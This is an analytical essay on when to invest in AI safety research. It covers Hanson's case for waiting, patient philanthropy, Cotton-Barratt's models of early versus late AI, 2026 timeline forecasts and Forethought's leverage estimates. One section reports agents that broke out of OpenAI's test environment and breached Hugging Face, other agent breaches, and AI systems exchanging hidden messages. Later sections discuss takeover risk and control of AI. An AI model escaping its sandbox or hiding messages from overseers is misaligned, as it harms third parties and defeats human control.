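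Hanson was sceptical that philosophy would help much. He thinks people do most of their useful safety work on concrete designs, the way engineers study a nuclear plant's plans and ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst. MIRI's experience partly supports his view, since developers of today's models have not needed its theory of idealised agents. However, Dai was arguing about the safest approaches, and today's developers don't claim to have found those.

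### Ten times the people

Commenters on Dai's post objected most to Hanson's fourth premise. One compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. Another noted that science as a whole has not sped up in proportion to the money and people devoted to it.

A third commenter, drawing on experience with software, guessed that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, ten programmers working for ten years produce as much as a hundred working for five, so a team that starts five years late would need ten times the staff to catch up. If Hanson's premise were taken literally, the hundred programmers could finish in one year.

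But if the problem needs a single breakthrough, many teams can search for it independently. If each team has a 1% chance of finding it per year, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of finding it within a year, the same as one team has over a century. The commenter who suggested this gave public-key encryption as an example of such a breakthrough and the moon landing as an example of the opposite. Alignment may contain problems of both kinds. Empirical work on existing models seems easy to spread over many teams, while theory may have more of what Ord calls serial depth.

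### What saving earns

Hanson compares doing analysis now with investing the money and paying for more analysis later. Waiting is better if the return on the investment is higher than the rate at which a dollar becomes less useful. Soares's preference for getting money early implies that that rate was at least 14.9% a year for MIRI in 2015.

Ordinary investments don't pay that much. At 5% a year above inflation, $10 million grows to $12.8 million in five years. At Soares's rate of two later dollars for one early one, that was worth no more than $6.4 million in 2015. The stock market was strong in those years, but an index fund of large American companies, with dividends reinvested, would still have turned the $10 million into roughly $17 million, less than the $20 million needed to break even. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips train AI models, would have done much better, because their price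 rose about twentyfold. Buying shares that will rise sharply if AI advances quickly is a sensible hedge for someone who would need the money most in that case, but very few donors thought of it in 2015.

The economist Philip Trammell gives the fullest defence of saving, which he calls patient philanthropy. Most investors want to enjoy their money within their own lifetimes, and interest partly compensates them for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people now and people in a century earns the same interest but doesn't mind the wait. But Trammell discounts for the chance that the fund will be lost, seized or spent by successors with other values, and he allows for spending immediately when the present offers unusually good opportunities.

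The gains from waiting are much larger when the delay is long. A dollar that earns 5% a year grows to $131 in a century, or to an expected $17 or so if there is also a 2% chance each year of losing everything. With the same return and risk, it grows to an expected $2 over the 25 years from 2015 to 2040. Donors in 2015 therefore gave up about 17 future dollars for each one they spent if Hanson is right about the date, but only about two if AI arrives in 2040. To justify not waiting, each dollar they spent had to do that many times as much good as a dollar spent later.

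Money may also become more useful with time. The tenfold gain that Ord saw in postponing specific research comes to 8% a year over 30 years, on top of investment returns. Soares thought a dollar lost value at nearly twice that rate if spending was delayed. Both could be right, because Soares was paying largely for influence over a new field, while Ord's estimate was for work on specific problems.

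Someone convinced by Trammell can accept fairly short timelines and still save most of the money. In a standard model where each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, and nobody else contributes, a donor should spend a share of the fund each year equal to the yearly chance that the money will become useless. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years works out at about 4.5% a year. Adding 2% for the ordinary ways of losing a fund, the donor should spend 6.5% each year and invest the rest.

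In AI safety, other donors change the result a lot. Dai pointed out that when the warning signs become clearer, plenty of money will arrive anyway, and savings will only add to a pool that the field already struggles to turn into qualified researchers. By AI Impacts' estimates, the field's spending doubled between 2015 and 2016. If each doubling does the same amount of good, an extra dollar did half as much good in 2016 as in 2015, and a saver would have needed a 100% return to break even. Trammell's patient donor benefits when impatient people are already funding present work, whereas a donor to AI safety in 2015 could expect most of the other money to come later.

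Researchers also can't save their labor for later. A funder who waits will have more money, but as Dai observed, a researcher who declines to work on alignment today does not cause more alignment researchers to appear in the future. She can learn something useful in the meantime, though the skill she most needs may come only from doing the work. Hanson answered that there is nothing to discuss if nobody can influence where the resources or the talent go. This is fair, but Dai had accepted that both could move to other causes today and objected only to the idea of saving them for later.

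Hanson gave another reason for caution, which also applies to Soares's figure. He argued that most people who work in a research area call for more money for it, so others should demand better evidence than their word. Dai replied that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's alignment research. That is some evidence that Christiano was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the date.

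### Mars and jet engines

Other critics thought it was too early to worry at all. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

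The history of the jet engine supports LeCun's argument, although his date is a poor choice because Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, had already applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. Studying the patent would not have revealed what went wrong with the Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked, and traced the fault to fatigue in the cabin. Manufacturers then built better cabins. Hanson expects this pattern, which works as long as the first disasters are small enough to learn from.

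Both critics still doubt the danger. Ng still dismissed fears of human extinction in 2023, and LeCun, who has since left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, maintains that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. But the claim that there is nothing to study is harder to defend now that companies sell systems that act on their own for hours.

Some sceptics no longer argue that advanced AI is far off. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has suggested at times that something like artificial general intelligence may already be here. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Yascha Mounk that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is in the same category as the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. This is an argument against worrying about extinction at any date, so it doesn't support starting safety work later.

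### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) makes a stronger case for patience, one that doesn't depend on AI being a century away. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but slow. After a new method is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to decide to use them, and whole industries have to reorganise around them. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect transformative effects to take decades.

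Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would look like but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to plan further ahead, and they think people will be better placed to prepare once AI is much more advanced. A legal scholar who reviewed their essay for Jotwell wrote more bluntly that anything people do today about superintelligence will turn out to be mistargeted.

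In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic action based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, because they think such action would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

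The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the thesis that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, concedes that the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that events have already disproved their predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Such failures matter because Narayanan and Kapoor offered their predictions as a way to tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

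Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed the case for waiting in a May 2026 essay. They argued that slow adoption protects workers from sudden change but does little to protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also judged that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation could gain a few months at most, so they argued for investing in defences immediately. Schools, hospitals and power grids need better computer security, and companies that sell synthetic DNA need to screen their orders. These measures help whether or not the threat comes from AI.

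Proponents of waiting themselves say that governments have done little of this. Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track". The May essay is more pessimistic, calling the official response so far underwhelming and describing an American federal government that struggles to legislate, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies. Dealing with problems as they appear depends on having institutions that can act at that point.

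Narayanan returned to the subject in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. In the version published on 13 July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. An August essay listed in *At a glance*, the pair's index of their work, is titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Hanson makes a similar exception, and both think waiting is reasonable unless AI advances in a sudden jump. Neither says how much preparation people would regret skipping if the jump came.

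### The break-in of July 2026

While Narayanan was preparing his text for publication, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been evaluating the agents in a closed test environment and that they hacked their way out. They seem to have been looking for help with the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some stores of source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, although this doesn't prove that the agents were unable to make one.

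The incident is a fair test of Hanson's third premise, that problems will become visible before it is too late, and the premise largely held. The problem appeared in a real system, long before any catastrophe, and left thousands of records to study. OpenAI published two technical reports. Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breaches by their own agents, though MIT Horizon's *Recent Developments* (2026) notes that Anthropic's agents reached the internet without having to break out, because somebody had failed to isolate the test environment.

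*My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the EA Forum, looks back on a year in which AI systems hacked outside databases and exchanged hidden messages. Its author nonetheless became more optimistic that people would notice a misaligned AI and stop it from taking over the world. Many in AI safety had feared a sudden jump from systems that posed no risk to systems that nobody could stop. A series of embarrassing but survivable incidents looks much more like what Hanson predicted.

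Hanson's other predictions were less accurate. In 2022 he wrote that he wasn't especially threatened by other people losing control of their AIs, because owners have good reasons to keep control and liability insurance can cover most harm to bystanders. Insurance could probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a bystander, but a similar attack on a hospital network might cause losses far beyond the limits of any policy. Hanson also expected people to have their own AI advisers to defend them, but Hugging Face tried and failed to use leading American models against the attackers and had to turn to Chinese ones.

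The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe offered no protection either. An unreleased prototype took part in the attack, so some of the harm came from a system that had no customers yet. Their explanation of why finished products change the economy slowly has little bearing on what a system does while its developers are still testing it.

A warning also has to reach people in time. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both became public only after the July attack. If someone had reported them promptly, developers might have tightened their test environments before July. Known incidents are also only the ones that somebody detected, so they provide little evidence of how often a more careful system might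 go unnoticed.

Those who favour waiting can fairly claim that the warning signs came first, that the damage was limited, and that researchers in 2026 can study actual misbehaviour of a kind that theorists in 2015 had to imagine. Opponents can fairly reply that the first clear sign was already a crime against a third party, and that most of the people best able to interpret it had joined the field before there was any misbehaviour to observe. A dozen people watching for signs could have raised the alarm, but it is much less likely that they could have investigated several companies' agents at once, advised governments and trained their own replacements in the months that followed.

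In 2019 Hanson suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system to help people decide when to begin building the field in earnest. One measure he favoured was the degree of automation in about 800 American occupations, whose pattern had barely changed in 20 years. The economy still showed little sign of disruption in May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were responding, cited average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Two months later, the agents had breached Hugging Face. A tracker based on security breaches would have indicated that it was time to start, even though one based on jobs would still have supported waiting.

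## How uncertainty about AI's arrival changes priorities

A tracker like the one Hanson suggested might show that AI has started to change the economy, but not when later changes will come. Researchers and donors have to set priorities before they know how long they have. In 2014 Toby Ord reasoned mostly from one rough date for advanced AI. A year later Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how priorities change when the date is uncertain.

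### Two models of early and late arrival

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that people should give early arrival of AI more weight than its probability alone would justify. If AI comes late, many other people will have decades to work on its safety. If it comes early, the few people already in the field will have to do most of the work, so each of them matters more. He defined "soon" as roughly human-level AI within 20 years (by 2035) and "later" as 20 to 70 years away (up to 2085), and he left out anything beyond that.

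Suppose making AI safe will take between ten and 100,000 researcher-years, and the answer is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Each step then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but takes ten times as much work. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth a tenth as much once ten times as much research has been done.

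In symbols, the chance of success is a + b ln r, where r is all the work that people do before the deadline, so an extra unit of work adds b/r. Its value also depends on p, the probability that AI arrives in the period in question, and on n, the relevance of work done today, which allows for Ord's nearsightedness. Multiplying these gives v = p × n × b/r. If b is the same for both periods, it cancels:

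v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

Assuming that b is the same for both periods introduces only a fairly small error. The value of b depends on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span, so even a span of six for one period and three for the other would change the result only by a factor of two.

Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues for numbers. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the field would do ten times as much work in total if AI came later. The result is

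0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

So an extra hour aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as an hour aimed at late AI, even though the same people thought AI was nearly five times as likely to arrive late as early.

This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme. Work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work people have already done, so someone who raises the total by 1% today also raises it by 1% at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI comes in 2030 or 2080. One more unit of work makes a bigger proportional difference where people have done little so far. If h is the work done up to now, the comparison becomes

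v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

since the median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late AI. In this model, work for late arrival is about half again as valuable as work for early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that both kinds of work had broadly similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in either would often beat a typical one in the other. He also thought people should probably do somewhat more work on early AI, and that those working on late AI should aim mainly to attract attention and further work.

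Only the second model gives a reason to think that 2015 was a special time. In the first, all the work done before the deadline adds up, so a year of research in 2015 counts for no more than one in 2030, and for less if the later researcher has a better idea of what to do. In the second, an extra year of work matters more when less has been done. Suppose the field had done 100 researcher-years of work by the end of 2015. If it then grew steadily from a dozen people to about 1,100 in 2025, it would have added about 2,400 more by then, and the total would reach roughly 3,600 by the end of 2026. One extra researcher-year raised the total by 1% in 2015 but raises it by only 0.03% now, so on these figures it did about 36 times as much good then as it does now.

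That holds only if the field grows because of its own earlier work. Progress in AI has presumably attracted many people who had never read the early research and would have joined anyway.

### How far to trust the numbers

All the estimates came from one institute. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after discussing it, and five estimated each of the other ratios without discussion. They disagreed widely. The ratio of probabilities ran from 0.17 to 1.7, relevance from 0.5 to 3, and total effort from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest figures gives

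0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.12,

and multiplying the highest gives

1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153.

The second model's result runs from 0.17 to 17.

These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, because probably nobody gave the lowest or the highest figure every time. With the median ratio of probabilities, 19 of the 25 possible combinations of the five relevance estimates and five effort estimates put early AI ahead, and 17 still do with the lowest ratio anyone gave. In the second model, only two of the five estimates of past work put early AI ahead at the median ratio. The choice of model therefore matters a lot, though Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's might also reverse the conclusion.

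He also warned that the models depend heavily on the logarithm. If the chance of success rose with the square root of effort, a tenfold larger total would cut the value of an extra hour by a factor of about 3.2 instead of ten. The first model would then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1.06, practically a tie. Safety work that consists of many separate fixes might follow the square root more closely than a search for one result of unknown difficulty would.

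Averaging over uncertain totals is a subtler problem. Suppose that if AI comes late, the field is equally likely to do 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years of work. The average is 50,500, but an extra year is worth a hundred times as much in the small field as in the large one. Its expected value is the same as in a field certain to do about 2,000, so using the simple average would undervalue work for late AI about 25-fold. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the calculation needs the expected value of 1/r, where r is the field's total work, but his colleagues may well have given simpler estimates.

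Cotton-Barratt also tried to guess, without a model, which kind of AI people would neglect. Nearby dangers are more vivid, which might draw people to work on early AI. But people also dislike looking silly, and if early arrival has a 1% chance, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted them. He thought the fear of embarrassment was probably stronger, so early AI would get too little attention.

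### What forecasters expect in 2026

In 2015 almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon. Many forecasters no longer think so, although they are forecasting different things.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly 2,000 forecasts pooled on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. To meet the forecast's definition of AGI, a single system must pass a long and adversarial conversation test, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. A system could therefore transform office work but not count as AGI because it failed to assemble the car.

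The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the person's cost. In the institute's April and May survey of its panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, is 2047.

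The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, and its forecast dates change quickly. Its main milestone has been the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid progress. The group's forecasts assume that people develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

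On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive at some point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds after METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR also said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which makes the estimate a shaky basis for such a large change.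 Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors.

Recent progress supports the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

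METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR recorded 3.1 hours for one model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This suggests that the experts underestimated how fast AI is progressing. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because a system can get good at long programming tasks well before it beats most professionals in every kind of office work.

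### The first model with current dates

Cotton-Barratt's dividing line of 2035 is still nine years away, so his first model can incorporate the new forecasts. What follows is only an illustration.

The ratio of total research effort if AI comes late to total effort if it comes early has probably fallen since 2015, because the field is much larger. The roughly 3,600 researcher-years already done count towards both totals. Suppose the field stays at 1,100 people. If AI comes in the middle of 2031, halfway through what remains of the early period, the total will be about 8,500 researcher-years. If it comes at the end of 2060, halfway through the later period, the total will be about 41,000, or nearly five times as much. In 2015 the median estimate was ten times, presumably because a tiny field had most of its growth ahead of it. More growth could raise the ratio again, to about 16 if the field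 had 5,000 people from 2036 onwards.

The table uses an effort ratio of 5 and keeps the 2015 relevance ratio of 1.5. The percentages for Ord and the institute's panel are rough interpolations between the dates for which they gave figures.

| Forecast | By 2035 | 2036–2085 | Value of early work relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 14% | 57% | 1.8 |
| Ord, transformative AI | 40% | 40% | 7.5 |
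| Metaculus, reported by 80,000 Hours | at least 50% | at most 50% | at least 7.5 |
| Brendan Halstead's automated coder, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | 80% | at most 20% | at least 30 |

Work aimed at early arrival is more valuable in every row of the table, even for a panel that expects AGI around 2050. The panel's result is fragile, though, because the two kinds of work are about equally valuable if present work is equally relevant to both periods and the effort ratio is 4.

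The second model could easily give the opposite answer, because it depends on how much work people have already done for each period. If three-quarters of that work was for early AI, Ord's forecast would make an hour of work for late AI three times as valuable as an hour for early AI. Nobody seems to have counted the work, and people disagree even about which period the field favors. Ord fears that the field has gone beyond hedging against early AI and is betting on it. A reader replied that people aren't hedging well, because many study problems other than alignment on the assumption that AI will come late.

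### Planning for a range of dates

Ord thinks it is a mistake to argue over whether timelines are short or long. In "Broad Timelines", posted on the EA Forum on 18 March 2026, he argued that people should spread their probability widely because well-informed experts still disagree. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. One reader objected that nobody could tell when AI had become able to take over the world, which is part of Ord's definition of transformative AI. Ord replied that he wanted the date by which people must have solved alignment. A clearer test, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, might depend on whether the law still requires a human for the last 1%.

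Even the best-known advocates of short timelines have been very uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. He gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

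Because AI could arrive at any time within a wide range of dates, Ord urges governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving it more weight than its probability alone would warrant. He compares a minister who picks whichever date they like to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. People also can't wait for the uncertainty to disappear, because it will probably last until AI is about to arrive.

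Ord also wants people to prepare for a changed world. By 2035, China will have had 13 years under American export controls to build its own chip industry, today's leading AI companies may have failed in a crash, and unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. Plans that depend on who runs a particular company or government could be useless by then, while ideas that seem politically impossible today could become practical. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

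This is why Ord still favours founding fields, writing books and doing foundational research. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers the book one of the best things he has done. Transformative AI didn't arrive during that decade, so these examples show what slow projects can achieve but not how likely they are to finish in time.

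Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. He puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at somewhat over 40%, so a ten-year project keeps a little under 60% of its value. It should still be the better choice if the next best option pays off quickly but is less than about half as good. For someone who puts the chance at 80%, the slow project needs to be five times as good as the quick one.

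One commenter on Ord's essay accepted most of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter put the chance of full automation of AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also argued that work aimed at early AI tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less often useful if AI comes early. The history of the early research agendas partly supports this, since problems that people could study with the tools of 2016 mostly outlasted MIRI's theory of idealised agents.

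Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he objected to advising everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather people specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s. A young researcher can then commit fully to one date without the whole field depending on it, but somebody has to keep track of the overall balance.

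### Where effort has the most leverage

Cotton-Barratt compared chances of averting a catastrophe and assumed that success would be worth the same whenever AI arrived. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (22 January 2026) drops this assumption. Leverage means how much a unit of effort achieves if a given scenario comes about. The note compares three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

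Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI and F the value of the future if there is none. The expected value of the future is P × F, so a small change in it is

ΔV = F × ΔP + P × ΔF.

Making takeover less likely contributes F × ΔP, which is worth more when the future at stake is better. Improving the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, contributes P × ΔF, which is worth more when humanity is likely to keep control.

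The usual argument for prioritizing short timelines concerns ΔP, the amount by which work can reduce the chance of AI takeover. If AI comes by 2027, the risk of takeover is higher and few people are working to reduce it, so each of them can do more. Forethought accepts this but says it leaves out F, the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. On short timelines, AI would probably improve very fast once it had automated its own research. Institutions would get little warning, and a handful of people might seize power or settle humanity's values too hastily. On long timelines, China is more likely to gain a decisive lead, which Forethought expects would concentrate power further. Even so, it estimates that F is 30–50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one.

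If the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, a person should therefore prioritize the 2027 scenario if they can reduce the risk there by at least 30–50% more than in 2035. For example, if they could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. If the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, they would need about 2.6 to 3 points.

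Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once may well meet the condition for equally likely scenarios. Funders probably don't, because on short timelines skilled people are scarcer than money. A donor can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years, because new organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train. If AI arrives later, donors can increase their spending gradually and perhaps hire AI systems to do some of the research. The note therefore advises funders who want to prevent takeover to concentrate on scenarios in which AI arrives nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, it tentatively recommends focusing on timelines of ten years or more, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid takeover.

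A new researcher fits neither group well. By late November 2026, the end of the 2027 scenario was 13 months away, so someone who started a doctorate that autumn could contribute little in that scenario but might contribute a great deal by 2035.

### Testing the 30–50%

The estimate comes from two contributors, Mia and Will, who each multiplied four probabilities. They estimated the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of giving power to enough people with good values, and of those people reasoning and cooperating well enough to act on them. Mia's figures for 2027 are

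0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21,

and for 2035 they are

0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27.

The 2035 future is thus about 30% better. Will's totals are 0.044 and 0.068, a difference of about 54%.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the last two probabilities, which are also the hardest to estimate. If they were the same in 2035 as in 2027, Mia's advantage would shrink to about 4% and Will's to 6%. Mia called her figures for both probabilities illegible guesses, and Will felt particularly unsure about the last. They agree on the direction of the effect, but for 2027 Mia put the chance of good enough values at 57% and Will put it at 16%. Forethought concedes that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. It considers the general point about F more important than the numbers.

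Mia's figures for 2045 also seem to contain a slip. The four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. The 2035 future would then be worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93%. This doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

The assumption about China matters more. Mia put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive lead. If the United States does, she put it at 22% in the 2027 scenario, falling to 7% by 2045. If a Chinese lead carried only the American level of risk, her chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise with every delay, from 79% to 92% to 94%, instead of peaking in 2035. Her view of China also informs some of the later probabilities, so anyone who rejects it would have to revise those too.

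The note also assumes that nearly all the value lies in reaching one of the best possible futures. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive would see little difference between preventing a takeover in 2027 and preventing one in 2035. For that person, F is about the same in both scenarios, so the comparison again depends on how much risk people can remove, which is what Cotton-Barratt modelled. Even the full 30–50% adjustment is small compared with his uncertainties. Dividing his 3.3 by 1.3 or 1.5 gives between 2.2 and 2.5.

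Growth in a donor's resources is a weaker reason to favour later arrival dates when the rest of the field is growing too. Forethought observes that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. But if success depends on the logarithm of everyone's combined effort, a donor gains from growth only by growing faster than the rest of the field. The number of people in AI safety rose by more than 50% a year from 2015 to 2025, so a donor whose fund grew by 25% a year would have contributed a shrinking share of the effort.

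People in AI safety may also lose influence over time. Many now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so these companies may quickly adopt a good idea about what to study. Forethought expects this access to diminish if AI takes longer, because governments may take over the most advanced projects or China may pull ahead. People who can influence today's companies therefore have a reason to promote their research priorities now. But if other companies lead by 2035, the priorities today's leaders adopted in 2026 will matter only to the extent that the new leaders copy them.

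## Whether to leave safety research to future AI systems

Hanson advised people to wait because he thought AI was far off. More recently, some people who think AI is close have found a different reason to wait. They expect AI systems to do most alignment research within a few years, so fast that whatever people achieve on their own before then will add little.

### Six months of work for five weeks

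Suppose a safety project takes 12 months by hand, and in six months tools will arrive that make the work five times as fast. Someone who starts now will be halfway through when the tools arrive. The other half takes 6/5 = 1.2 months, so she finishes after 7.2 months. Someone who waits for the tools needs 12/5 = 2.4 months once they arrive, and finishes after 8.4 months. The six months of work done before the tools arrive therefore bring the result forward by 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

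Starting a project t months before tools arrive that work s times as fast saves t/s months, provided the project isn't finished by then. If the tools are 50 times as fast, six months of early work saves less than four days.

But five weeks can matter. If a company needs the result by month 8, only the early starter delivers it in time. The early start changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between 7.2 and 8.4 months. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next five years, the chance of that is 1.2/60, or 2%. A 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe would be well worth six months of anyone's time, unless they could do something better with it.

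Tools rarely speed up every part of a project equally. Suppose three of the 12 months are for work they can't speed up at all, such as negotiating access to a company's models. If the early starter does this work first, she still finishes after 7.2 months. If she leaves it until last, she finishes after 9.6 months, and someone who waits for the tools before starting finishes after 10.8. So a person who expects good tools soon has a reason to start now on the work they won't speed up, and to leave the rest until they arrive.

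### Crunch time

How much the tools can achieve also depends on how long people can safely use them. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, uses "crunch time" to mean the period when AI can do much of AI research but is not yet beyond human control. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she said that without a deliberate slowdown it might take about 12 months to get from automated AI research to a superintelligence that could easily take over the world.

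OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI to make later AI safe. Cotra is fairly optimistic about this plan, but only if crunch time lasts at least six months to a year and people notice it coming. If AI tools made research five times as fast, 12 months of crunch time would produce five years of work at today's pace, which is too little for a problem that would otherwise take ten years. If AI went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, there would be no time to use it for safety.

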